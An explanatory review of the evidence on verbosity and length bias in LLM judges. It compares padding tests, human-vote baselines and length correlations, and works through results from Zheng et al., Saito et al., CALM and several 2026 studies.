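# Verbosity and length bias in LLM judges: the evidence

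## What is verbosity bias, and how can it be told apart from a sound preference for fuller answers?

Verbosity bias, or length bias, is the tendency of a large language model (LLM) acting as a judge to favour the longer of two answers by more than its quality warrants. Since 2023, developers have used LLMs, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to grade LLM-written answers to open-ended questions, because such questions have no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. The practice spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that the verdicts of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. They also listed a bias towards long answers among the judges' faults. This bias is hard to prove, because a judge that picks the longer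 answer may simply be picking the better one.

### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge receives a question, one or more answers and an instruction, and returns a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the model P generates the verdict E from the material x combined with a context C, which is mainly the instruction. The model generates the verdict like any other text, so any feature of the material can affect the verdict, including length and layout.

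In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Some set-ups allow ties, and a few distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison becomes laborious with many models because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes. A preference for longer answers can affect both methods, giving those answers more wins in pairwise comparison or higher scores in single-answer grading.

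These errors matter because people use the verdicts, for example to rank models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a reference model, and ranks the models by their share of wins. When Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, told GPT-4 to write detailed, relevant and logical answers, the same model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70%. Rankings also depend on which judge is used. Of 15 head-to-head orderings examined in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), 12 held in every re-run of the main judge but only 8 held under every judge, though length may not be the reason.

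Verdicts also serve as training labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge picks the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the chat model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues put the price of a machine verdict at about $0.05, a fifteenth of the price of a human one. They warned that biased labels could produce chatbots that give long replies to simple questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human preferences greatly amplified a slight length skew in the data.

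### Verbosity, formatting and position

Verbosity bias concerns length alone, and a negative value means the judge favours the shorter answer more than its quality warrants. Formatting bias, or style bias, is a preference for lists, bold type, headings and similar layout when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured it by showing judges the same content once with such layout and once as plain prose.

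Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. If P(a, b) is the probability that answer a wins when the judge sees a first and b second, a judge without position bias satisfies P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a). The usual precaution, which Zheng and colleagues adopted, is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie.

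Anyone measuring length effects needs this precaution, or at least a balanced order. In Soumik's test set, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 pairs, and an early version of the analysis scored the verdicts by position. It therefore counted a preference for the first answer as a preference for length, which inflated the figures until Soumik rescored each verdict by actual length. Answer order can also inflate a judge's measured accuracy. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reused data from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, which always put the better answer first. A judge that merely favoured the first answer would have looked accurate, so they shuffled the order.

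### Why the longer answer may deserve to win

Longer answers often include an extra reasoning step, a caveat or an example, and the instructions given to judges reflect this. The prompt that Lukassen and colleagues took from CALM lists depth and level of detail among its criteria, then a few lines later instructs the judge not to let length influence the verdict. To follow both instructions, a judge must be able to distinguish added detail from mere added length.

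Hu and colleagues tried to separate verbosity bias from a sound preference for fuller answers. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions normally, concisely and in detail, then judge the answers. It preferred the detailed answers to the normal ones, and the normal ones to the concise ones. But when they pasted the normal answer three times in a row, which triples the length and adds no information, it lost to the single copy. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. They concluded that length works mainly through the amount of information. GPT-4 was therefore not simply rewarding word count, but the results don't show whether the extra information was worth reading. In one of their examples, on whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a very long answer and people preferred a much shorter one.

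Saito and colleagues argue that verbosity should count when someone evaluates an answer, unlike gender and race, which should play no part in a decision. A judge that ignored length entirely would be a bad judge of summaries. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods for removing the effect of length from reward models weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

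The definition of verbosity bias depends on the phrase "beyond what its quality warrants", but nobody has a direct measure of what quality warrants. Researchers have instead built pairs of answers they believe are equal in quality, used human verdicts as the standard, or looked only at the association between length and the judge's verdict.

### Padding tests

A padding test lengthens an answer without adding information and checks whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues ran the first one on LLM judges. The CALM version, which Lukassen and colleagues extended, prompts GPT-4-Turbo to add relevant but redundant phrases. One item is a word problem about the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. The original solution is 41 words long. The padded one is 79 words long and follows the same steps to the same answer, $1, with additions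 such as "interestingly enough" and "quite simply".

Because the design holds the question, the facts and the reasoning fixed, a preference for the 79 words can hardly come from extra substance. But it also assumes that the padding is worth nothing or less than nothing, and researchers disagree on which. Soumik expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 and treated a tie as the correct verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) appends repeated sentences and counts the result as strictly worse. A judge that picks the short version is therefore right by *BabelJudge*'s standard but has a negative bias by Soumik's. *BabelJudge*'s standard seems fairer where the padding is pure repetition, since the reader loses time and gains nothing.

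Crude padding can also make a test too easy. A judge may reject a text pasted three times, as GPT-4 did, and still overrate fluent elaboration. A test can also overstate the bias if the model that pads the answer improves it in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos when told to change something else. If the original has typos and the padded version has none, a preference for the padded version may be a preference for good spelling. *RATE* proposes rewriting the answer twice, for instance longer and then short again, and comparing the two rewrites, so that both carry the same side effects.

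It also matters which answer is padded. If a judge is biased against padding and only the worse answer is padded, the bias favors the correct verdict and looks like accuracy. The bias does visible harm only when the better answer is padded, so Lukassen and colleagues padded each in turn. They also sent every original prompt twice, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. They then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after padding. In a hypothetical case where 12% change after padding and 9% on repetition, padding accounts for 3 percentage points.

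Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer is a full answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one is more complete. A judge biased toward length and a judge that assesses quality will both choose the longer answer here, so these pairs distinguish the two only when combined with the padded pairs. The length-biased judge picks the longer answer in both sets, while the quality-based judge picks it only when the shorter one is missing something.

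### Human-baseline tests

A human-baseline test leaves the answers alone. It collects pairs on which people have already voted, asks the judge about the same pairs, and splits the results by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer. Saito and colleagues introduced this design for LLM judges, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the same measure:

bias = agreement where people chose the longer answer − agreement where people chose the shorter one

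A judge that favours length will agree with the human vote more often in the first group than in the second, which gives a positive value. The test is realistic because it uses natural answers, but it assumes that the human vote is the right measure of quality.

People may also favour length, and Saito and colleagues saw such a tendency in the human votes they used. Because the measure compares the judge with those voters, it misses any fault they share, and it gives a negative bias to a judge that favours length less than they do. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports a negative bias from a regression version of the comparison. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. Saito and colleagues argue that matching people is enough for someone who wants a cheap replacement for human labels. It is not enough for someone who wants to know which answer is better, because human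 graders can also agree with one another on surface cues, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*.

The measure can also show a bias where there is none. In an invented set of 100 pairs, people prefer the longer answer in 60 (45 clearly and 15 narrowly) and the shorter in 40 (10 clearly and 30 narrowly). Such a pattern is likely if longer answers are better on average. If a judge ignores length and agrees with people on every clear pair and 60% of the narrow ones, its agreement is 54 out of 60, or 90%, where people chose the longer answer, and 28 out of 40, or 70%, where they chose the shorter. The formula gives a bias of 20 points, but only because narrow preferences are more common where people chose the shorter answer.

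Another limitation is that the formula records only which answer is longer, not by how much. Saito and colleagues recommend also plotting agreement against the difference in length.

### Length correlations

The easiest approach is to measure the association between the judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers, or between its scores and the length of each answer. This requires no rewritten answers or voters. But the raw association doesn't control for any other factor, so it can count as bias only if length and quality are unrelated in the data.

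Reber and colleagues showed how misleading the raw comparison can be by testing it on a classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative, which length should barely affect. They selected reviews so that the long ones were more often positive. The raw comparison then showed a large effect of length, which grew as they made the selection more lopsided, while the double-rewrite method still showed almost none. On real reward models, the raw estimates for length were again much larger than the double-rewrite ones, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" there may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. LLM judges differ from reward models, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

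An obvious fix is to add a measure of quality to the calculation. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores rose with length, but the association effectively vanished once human scores for the same answers entered the regression, so the raw correlation would have been misleading. However, controlling for human scores has the same weakness as the human baseline, because it also removes any preference for length that people share with the judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares human and judge scores before and after controlling for length, and treats this as a robustness check rather than a causal analysis, which seems right.

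### One judge, several results

A hypothetical judge rates quality with perfect accuracy on a ten-point scale, then adds half a point to the longer answer. The table shows this judge's results under each of the three designs. All figures are invented.

| Test | What the judge does | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Padding: 100 answers against padded versions of equal quality | Picks the padded version 100 times | Extreme bias |
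| Human baseline: 100 pairs at least two points apart; the longer answer is better in 60 | Agrees with people on all 100 | No bias |
| Raw length correlation on the same 100 pairs | Picks the longer answer 60 times | Mild bias |
| Human baseline, after 20 of the 40 wins for the shorter answer shrink to 0.3 points | Agrees on 60 of 60 and on 20 of 40 | Bias of 50 points |
| The same pairs, with voters who also add half a point for length | Agrees with people on all 100 | No bias |

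The half point applies in every row. It decides every verdict when the answers are equal in quality. When one answer is two points better, the half point never changes the verdict, so the judge appears unbiased. In the raw correlation, the judge seems mildly biased, although all of its verdicts on those pairs are correct.

There is some evidence that real systems behave like this. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. Across most of their bias tests, including padding, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exact figures may differ for ordinary LLM judges. But a judge can pass a test made of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and still choose by length when two models are nearly equal in strength,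 which is where a judge is most needed to rank them.

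## What did Zheng et al. and Saito et al. find in 2023?

In 2023 two research groups measured verbosity bias in LLM judges and came to different conclusions about GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues padded answers with repetition and found that GPT-4 rarely preferred the padded version, while two other judges almost always did. Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes and found a clear bias towards longer answers. The developers have since retired these models, and the figures don't carry over to newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports very small verbosity bias for 21 newer judges, and Soumik found that even the direction of the bias differs between model families.

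### The repetitive-list attack

Zheng and colleagues used chat models' answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions. They picked 23 answers that contained a numbered list, asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list with no new information. Each judge then compared the padded answer with the original, and failed if it preferred the padded one.

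One question is what the central dogma of molecular biology is, which processes it involves and who named it. The original answer lists transcription and translation. The padded answer lists "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased", then the two original items. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, called the padded answer more detailed and accurate. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, also chose it, partly because it mentioned who coined the term, although both answers included this in identical words. GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy and chose the original.

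Zheng and colleagues published percentages, which correspond to the counts below. The last column gives the exact 95% binomial interval for each rate.

| Judge | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 72% to 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 72% to 99% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 8.7% | 1% to 28% |

Chance can't explain the difference between GPT-4 and the other two judges, but GPT-4's failure rate is very uncertain. One more failure would have raised it to 13%. A judge that preferred the padding a quarter of the time would fail two or fewer times in about one such test in twenty. Ties counted as passes, so GPT-4 may also have missed the repetition in some of the 21 pairs it passed.

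As a control, Zheng and colleagues showed the judges two identical answers, and the judges always declared a tie. This rules out a judge that always picks a winner, but it doesn't rule out position bias. When the judges compared two similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, Claude-v1 favoured whichever came first in 75% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%. An original answer and its padded copy are also similar but not identical. In the central dogma example, the padded answer comes first, and the description of the attack doesn't mention reversing the order. If the padded answer always came first, position bias could account for part of the 91.3%, though hardly all of it for GPT-3.5.

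### Doubled news summaries

Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) found a bias in the opposite direction in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*. They had language models summarise sets of ten news articles, and GPT-4 judged the summaries on faithfulness (whether the articles support the summary's claims) and coverage (how much of the required information it includes). To test for verbosity bias, they compared each summary with a version that repeated its full text. The repetition changes neither the claims nor the coverage, so a fair judge would give both versions the same score.

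| Criterion | Format | Single copy preferred | Doubled copy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Single-answer grading | 41.4% | 20.6% |
| Faithfulness | Pairwise comparison | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Coverage | Single-answer grading | 53.5% | 16.3% |
| Coverage | Pairwise comparison | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The coverage result surprised Huang and colleagues, who had expected GPT-4 to find longer summaries more complete. Some of the differences in single-answer grading are probably noise, since a judge that scores two texts separately may score them differently by chance. But noise should favour each version about equally, so it is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 53% and 16%. Repetition harms neither faithfulness nor coverage, the two qualities GPT-4 was asked to grade, though a reader might sensibly dislike it.

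The preference almost disappeared in pairwise comparison, where GPT-4 could see that both versions had the same content. But the pairwise prompts also told GPT-4 not to let length influence it, and the single-answer prompts did not, so the instruction may explain part of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues' default pairwise prompt includes the same instruction, and it didn't always work there.

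### Longer answers to three creative prompts

Saito and colleagues thought lists and summaries were too narrow a basis for general claims. They also noted that neither study had checked whether people shared the judges' preferences. Their first experiment used natural answers without padding. Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a small open chat model, wrote 100 answers to each of three prompts: a travel blog post about Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, judging each pair in both orders. Saito and colleagues then plotted the verdicts against the percentage difference in word count.

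GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer on all three prompts, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. For the smartphone post, its verdicts varied widely when the lengths were close. Because the curve had a different shape for each prompt, Saito and colleagues thought it would be hard to correct verdicts for length afterwards.

They acknowledge that this experiment can't prove bias, because Vicuna's longer answers may have been better. The Hawaii prompt asks for cultural experiences and must-see attractions, and a longer post has room for more of both. In a sample verdict on that prompt, GPT-4 gave the wider range of experiences as its reason. The result also applies only to creative writing, which they chose because answers in other categories varied too little in length and GPT-4 judged those categories poorly.

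### Comparing the judge with human votes

In their second experiment, Saito and colleagues measured GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against human votes from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic researchers describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers had chatted with a model and chosen between two possible replies at each turn. Saito and colleagues showed the judges pairs of whole conversations and asked which assistant was more helpful. The judges often agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one.

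To express this as a number, they borrowed a criterion from research on algorithmic fairness called accuracy parity, which requires a model to be right equally often for two groups. Here the groups are the pairs in which people chose the longer answer and the pairs in which they chose the shorter. Label the two answers 0 and 1. Let Y be the answer the person chose, Y′ the answer the judge chose, and S the longer answer. People chose the longer answer when S = Y and the shorter when S = 1 − Y. Accuracy parity then requires:

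P(Y′ = Y | S = Y) = P(Y′ = Y | S = 1 − Y)

The usual measure of a departure from parity is the absolute difference between the two sides. Saito and colleagues kept the sign, because a judge can also lean towards short answers, as GPT-4 did with Huang and colleagues' summaries. They also used error rates instead of agreement rates:

bias = P(Y′ = 1 − Y | S = 1 − Y) − P(Y′ = 1 − Y | S = Y)

The bias is the judge's error rate when people preferred the shorter answer, minus its error rate when they preferred the longer one. An error is any disagreement with the human vote, so the error rate is one minus the agreement rate, and the bias equals the difference in agreement defined earlier.

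Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 120 of 200 pairs and the shorter in 80. The judge disagrees with them on 18 of the 120, or 15%, and on 40 of the 80, or 50%. Its bias is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.

The measured values were 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's error rate was about 33 percentage points higher when people preferred the shorter answer. Saito and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 but was still biased. They gave no margin of error for either value and didn't explain how they counted ties, which their prompt allowed but their formula doesn't account for.

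### What else can make the measure positive

Wei, He and colleagues (2024) use an equivalent formula in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* and call the result a relative length bias. A positive value is harder to interpret than it looks.

The formula ignores how much the answers differ in length. For example, two judges could each wrongly choose the longer answer in 40 of 80 pairs. If one makes all these mistakes where the lengths differ by a few words, length is an unlikely cause, but it is a likely cause if the other makes them all where one answer is three times as long. Both judges would still get the same bias value if their error rates on the remaining pairs were equal.

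Errors in the human votes can also produce a positive value. In a sample of about 320 HH-RLHF comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about a quarter of the time. Wei and colleagues report that in the helpfulness part of the dataset, people preferred the longer answer in 222 of every 400 pairs. The table shows how this could happen if the longer answer were really better in 244 of the 400 pairs and a quarter of the votes were wrong regardless of length.

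| | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote is correct | 183 | 117 |
| Vote is wrong | 39 | 61 |
| Total | 222 | 178 |
| Error rate of a perfect judge | 18% | 34% |

A perfect judge would pick the better answer every time and disagree with people only where their vote is wrong. It would still get a bias of 0.17, about half of GPT-4's 0.328. The estimate is rough, because the Anthropic researchers suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, and crowdworkers' mistakes may well depend on length. But it suggests that mistaken votes could account for a substantial part of GPT-4's measured bias.

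Random errors by the judge have the opposite effect, because they pull both error rates towards 50% and narrow the gap. Wei and colleagues estimate these errors by asking the judge the same question five times. If a judge's verdict flips at random with probability q, and q is the same in both groups, dividing the measured bias by 1 − 2q removes the effect. With q = 0.1, a measured bias of 0.35 becomes 0.44. Saito and colleagues did not make this correction.

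HH-RLHF also has a red-teaming part, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful reply in each pair. Saito and colleagues don't specify which part they used. They asked the judges only about helpfulness, so if their sample included red-teaming pairs, some of the disagreements may reflect the difference between harmlessness and helpfulness.

Using length as a cue may also help a judge agree with people more often. For example, suppose a judge can identify the answer people preferred in half of the 400 pairs, spread evenly across both groups, and has to guess in the rest. If it guesses at random, it agrees with people on about 300 pairs and has no bias. If it always guesses the longer answer, it agrees on all 222 pairs where people chose the longer answer and on 89 of the 178 where they chose the shorter. The total is slightly higher, at 311, but the judge's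 bias is 0.50. Guessing by length is a reasonable strategy for a developer who wants cheap labels that match human ones, but every mistake then favours the longer answer.

In the earlier example, narrow preferences made an unbiased judge look biased. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a similar problem in measuring fairness. When groups have different distributions of risk, their error rates will generally differ even if the decision-maker applies the same threshold to everyone. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 therefore gives better evidence than either value alone, provided both judged the same pairs, because flaws in the votes would affect both models.

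### Why GPT-4 passed one test and failed the other

GPT-4 had different tasks in the two studies. In the repetitive-list attack, the extra text restates a list that appears a few lines below it, and a judge only has to detect the repetition. In HH-RLHF, the two replies usually differ in content, and the longer one may contain something useful that the shorter one lacks. GPT-4 could therefore reject obvious repetition and still give too much credit for added material. Hu and colleagues' later results with GPT-4 fit this pattern.

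HH-RLHF also contains more close comparisons, because the two replies often came from the same model and could be nearly equal in quality. A slight preference for length could then decide the verdict. In Zheng et al.'s attack, a judge that found no difference in quality could pass by declaring a tie.

The two studies also used different standards of success. Zheng and colleagues knew that the padding added nothing, so an unbiased judge could score zero. Saito and colleagues counted every disagreement with a human vote as an error, and those votes were so noisy that even a perfect judge could score well above zero. The 8.7% and the 0.328 therefore measure different quantities.

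Both studies found GPT-4 less biased toward length than GPT-3.5, but by very different margins. In Zheng et al., GPT-3.5 preferred the padded list in 21 of 23 cases and GPT-4 in 2. In Saito et al., the models' scores against human votes were only 0.10 apart. GPT-4 may have become much better at recognising redundancy but changed less in how it weighed length against other qualities. Saito et al. suggest that both models may have learned to choose longer answers from human votes that favoured length, as those in HH-RLHF did, but they did not test this.

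## How much does the bias differ between judge models, and has it shrunk?

Judge models differ widely in how they treat length, and some tend to favour the shorter answer. The clearest change over time is in how they treat padding, which GPT-3.5 rewarded but five judges from 2026 penalise. It is less clear whether judges have stopped favouring the longer of two answers of similar quality. In the most direct test, which covered five models from 2024 and 2025, three still preferred the longer answer.

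### CALM's padding test

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CALM benchmark and used it to test six judges. The verbosity test used 500 questions from two maths datasets and one school science dataset. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers of about equal length to each question, one clear and one muddled, and then padded the muddled one. The judges compared the two answers before and after the padding, and also judged the original pair a second time.

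Ye and colleagues reported a robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after padding, and a consistency rate, which is the share that stay the same when the judgment is repeated. The last column is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate.

| Judge | Same verdict after padding | Same verdict on repetition | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
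| Claude-3.5 | 95.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 11.0 |

With 500 pairs, GPT-4o's lead over the bottom three is far too large to be chance, but the order within the bottom three is unreliable. The robustness rate treats all changed verdicts alike, including changes in favour of the better answer, so it doesn't show the direction of the bias. In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues found that more padding changed more verdicts. Some judges became less likely to favour the very wordy answers, while others became more likely to.

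### The 2026 rerun

In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues reran the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five judges from 2026, this time padding each answer in turn. They measured the excess, which is the same difference calculated in the last column above.

The excess can understate the effect of padding, because a chance change sometimes undoes a change caused by padding. Suppose padding alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts and chance changes 10 of 100. Chance then reverses about 2 of the 20 and changes about 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts change. The excess is 26 − 10 = 16, not 20. These judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on the maths and science questions, so the understatement is small here.

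The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts with its 95% interval, and the share of verdicts for the better answer.

| Judge | Excess, worse answer padded | Excess, better answer padded | Accuracy before padding | Accuracy, worse padded | Accuracy, better padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 (12 to 19) | 7 (4 to 10) | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 2 (0 to 3) | 4 (2 to 6) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
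| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 (1 to 5) | 19 (15 to 22) | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 (−1 to 2) | 17 (14 to 21) | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 (0 to 3) | 14 (11 to 17) | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 (0 to 3) | 13 (10 to 16) | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 (−1 to 1) | 10 (7 to 13) | 97% | 98% | 87% |

Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose it, so its accuracy fell when the worse answer was padded and rose when the better one was. Padding made the 2026 judges less likely to choose an answer, whether it was the better or the worse one. It had little effect on GPT-4o. All seven judges received the same pairs and prompt, so these differences come from the judges.

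CALM's original design pads only the worse answer, so it would have given the 2026 judges a nearly perfect result and hidden their penalty for padding. When only the worse answer was padded, the penalty could only correct a few mistakes, as when GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 94% to 98%.

GPT-3.5's result also varied with the set-up, from a difference of about 10 points in CALM to 16 in the rerun. The fixed order of the answers in CALM's data may be one reason. On another set of pairs, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured whichever answer came first, and this may have led it to keep choosing the better answer in some of CALM's pairs despite the padding. The rerun also used a lower temperature (which makes the output less random), and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

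### What the padding results leave open

CALM's results come from judges that were told to ignore length. Newer models may simply follow that instruction better, and we can't distinguish this from a change in their underlying preference without a run that omits the instruction. The instruction doesn't explain the penalty for padding, though, because a judge that followed it perfectly would neither reward nor penalize length.

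A mild length bias would also be hard to detect with these pairs, because it would rarely outweigh the obvious difference in quality between the answers. Before any padding, every judge except GPT-3.5 picked the better answer at least 94% of the time. The muddled version of the pen problem, for example, includes the phrase "boom, you got the mag price". Ye and colleagues found that other biases changed more verdicts when the answers were closer in quality, and they suspected that large quality gaps hide bias. As a rough comparison, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases when Zheng and colleagues paired an answer with its own padded copy, but padding the worse answer in CALM's pairs changed only about 16% of its verdicts.

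Counting changed verdicts misses smaller shifts in a judge's probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues measured these shifts in typed decision models, in cases where padding an answer left the verdict unchanged. Padding the worse answer still moved the probability by more than 0.10 in 12% of these cases, and padding the better answer did so in 21%. Ordinary LLM judges may have similar hidden shifts, which would matter when two answers are close.

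Judges may also be right to penalize padding. Both answers in a CALM pair are correct and complete, so the better one is better because it is clearer and more coherent, and padding weakens that advantage. A careful reader might reasonably switch to the other answer if padding has made the clearer one tedious. Lukassen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the padded pairs, so treating GPT-6.1 Sol's drop from 94% to 75% as a loss of accuracy means assuming that the padded answer is still the better one.

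The overlap between judges gives some support to this reading. When padding the better answer changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another 2026 judge's verdict 46% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. This could mean that padding made those answers worse, or that the judges share a fault.

### Pairs meant to be equal in quality

Soumik's padding test compared longer and shorter answers that were meant to be equal in quality. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always declares a tie scores zero. With 50 pairs, a score of +0.40 means 20 more verdicts for the longer answer than for the shorter one.

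| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step with scoring criteria, both orders | Complete answer preferred to cut version, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

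If the judges declared few ties, each score has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.25 to ±0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did too. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. That could easily be chance, so the claim that Claude prefers concise answers is weakly supported. The gap between Llama and Claude is much less likely to be chance.

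The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step before its verdict, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, a net swing of 15 verdicts. When the prompt also included scoring criteria, all five judges had positive scores. Those criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, which may lead a judge to reward elaboration. Soumik's division of judges into those that favour length and those that don't therefore holds for the plain prompt, but much less well for the others.

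The pairs with a cut answer are most informative for Claude and GPT-4o. Claude preferred the complete answer in all 25 of them, so its score on the expanded pairs doesn't reflect a blanket preference for short answers. Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of quality, but the test can't show this because it has no pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

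In 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, the "expansion" that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote is shorter than the original, so the longer answer is not a padded copy. The paper's overview of results also still gives all the models a negative bias on these pairs, although three of the five scores in its own table are positive. That line was apparently left over from before Soumik corrected the scoring by position.

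### Small judges and large ones

A weak judge can have a far larger bias than a strong one, even when both are recent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless padding to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer is often superficially appealing. The verbosity score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

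Yang and colleagues don't give the formula for the score or specify which answer was padded, so 0.547 can't be compared with Soumik's +0.44. The contrast within their study is still informative, though Qwen3-1.7B is an extreme case. It picked the better answer in 46% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. Random guessing probably doesn't explain its high bias score, because the Qwen3 judges made nearly the same errors each time they judged a pair. The model seems to have relied consistently on the wrong features.

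Qwen3-1.7B and the MiniMax models differ in size, developer and training as well as release date, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of capability than about change over time. A developer who replaces a large judge with a small, cheap one could therefore bring back a bias that the larger judge mostly lacked.

Further training may also change a judge's bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B and two typed decision models adapted from it, Clef and Perplexity Decider. When they padded the better answer, the excess was 10 for Qwen3.8-27B, 6 for Clef and 2 for Perplexity Decider. The adapted models return their probabilities without writing an explanation first, so either the training or the missing explanation could be responsible for the difference.

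### Correlations close to zero

The strongest claim that the bias has shrunk comes from *Reliability without Validity*, which covers 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. Each judge evaluated 2,391 human-labelled MT-Bench comparisons in both orders. The paper measures verbosity bias as the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length, |A| − |B|. The correlations range from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper interprets this as a substantial fall in sensitivity to length over two model generations, but cautions that the result rests on a single prompt and doesn't show that the problem is solved.

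The figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence about MT-Bench. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that answer length and wins were strongly correlated on MT-Bench, for both human and LLM judges. Even an unbiased judge should therefore show a clearly positive correlation between length and wins, because it would often agree with people that the longer answer was better. The 21 judges did agree with people on 79% to 85% of the comparisons in which people had picked a winner.

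Suppose, as a simplified example, that people chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them 84% of the time whichever answer they chose. The judge picks the longer answer in about 57 pairs, 50 where it agrees with people and 6 or 7 where it doesn't. If the longer answer comes first half the time, the correlation between being longer and winning is about 0.14. This judge has no length bias, yet its correlation is more than ten times the highest value in the study.

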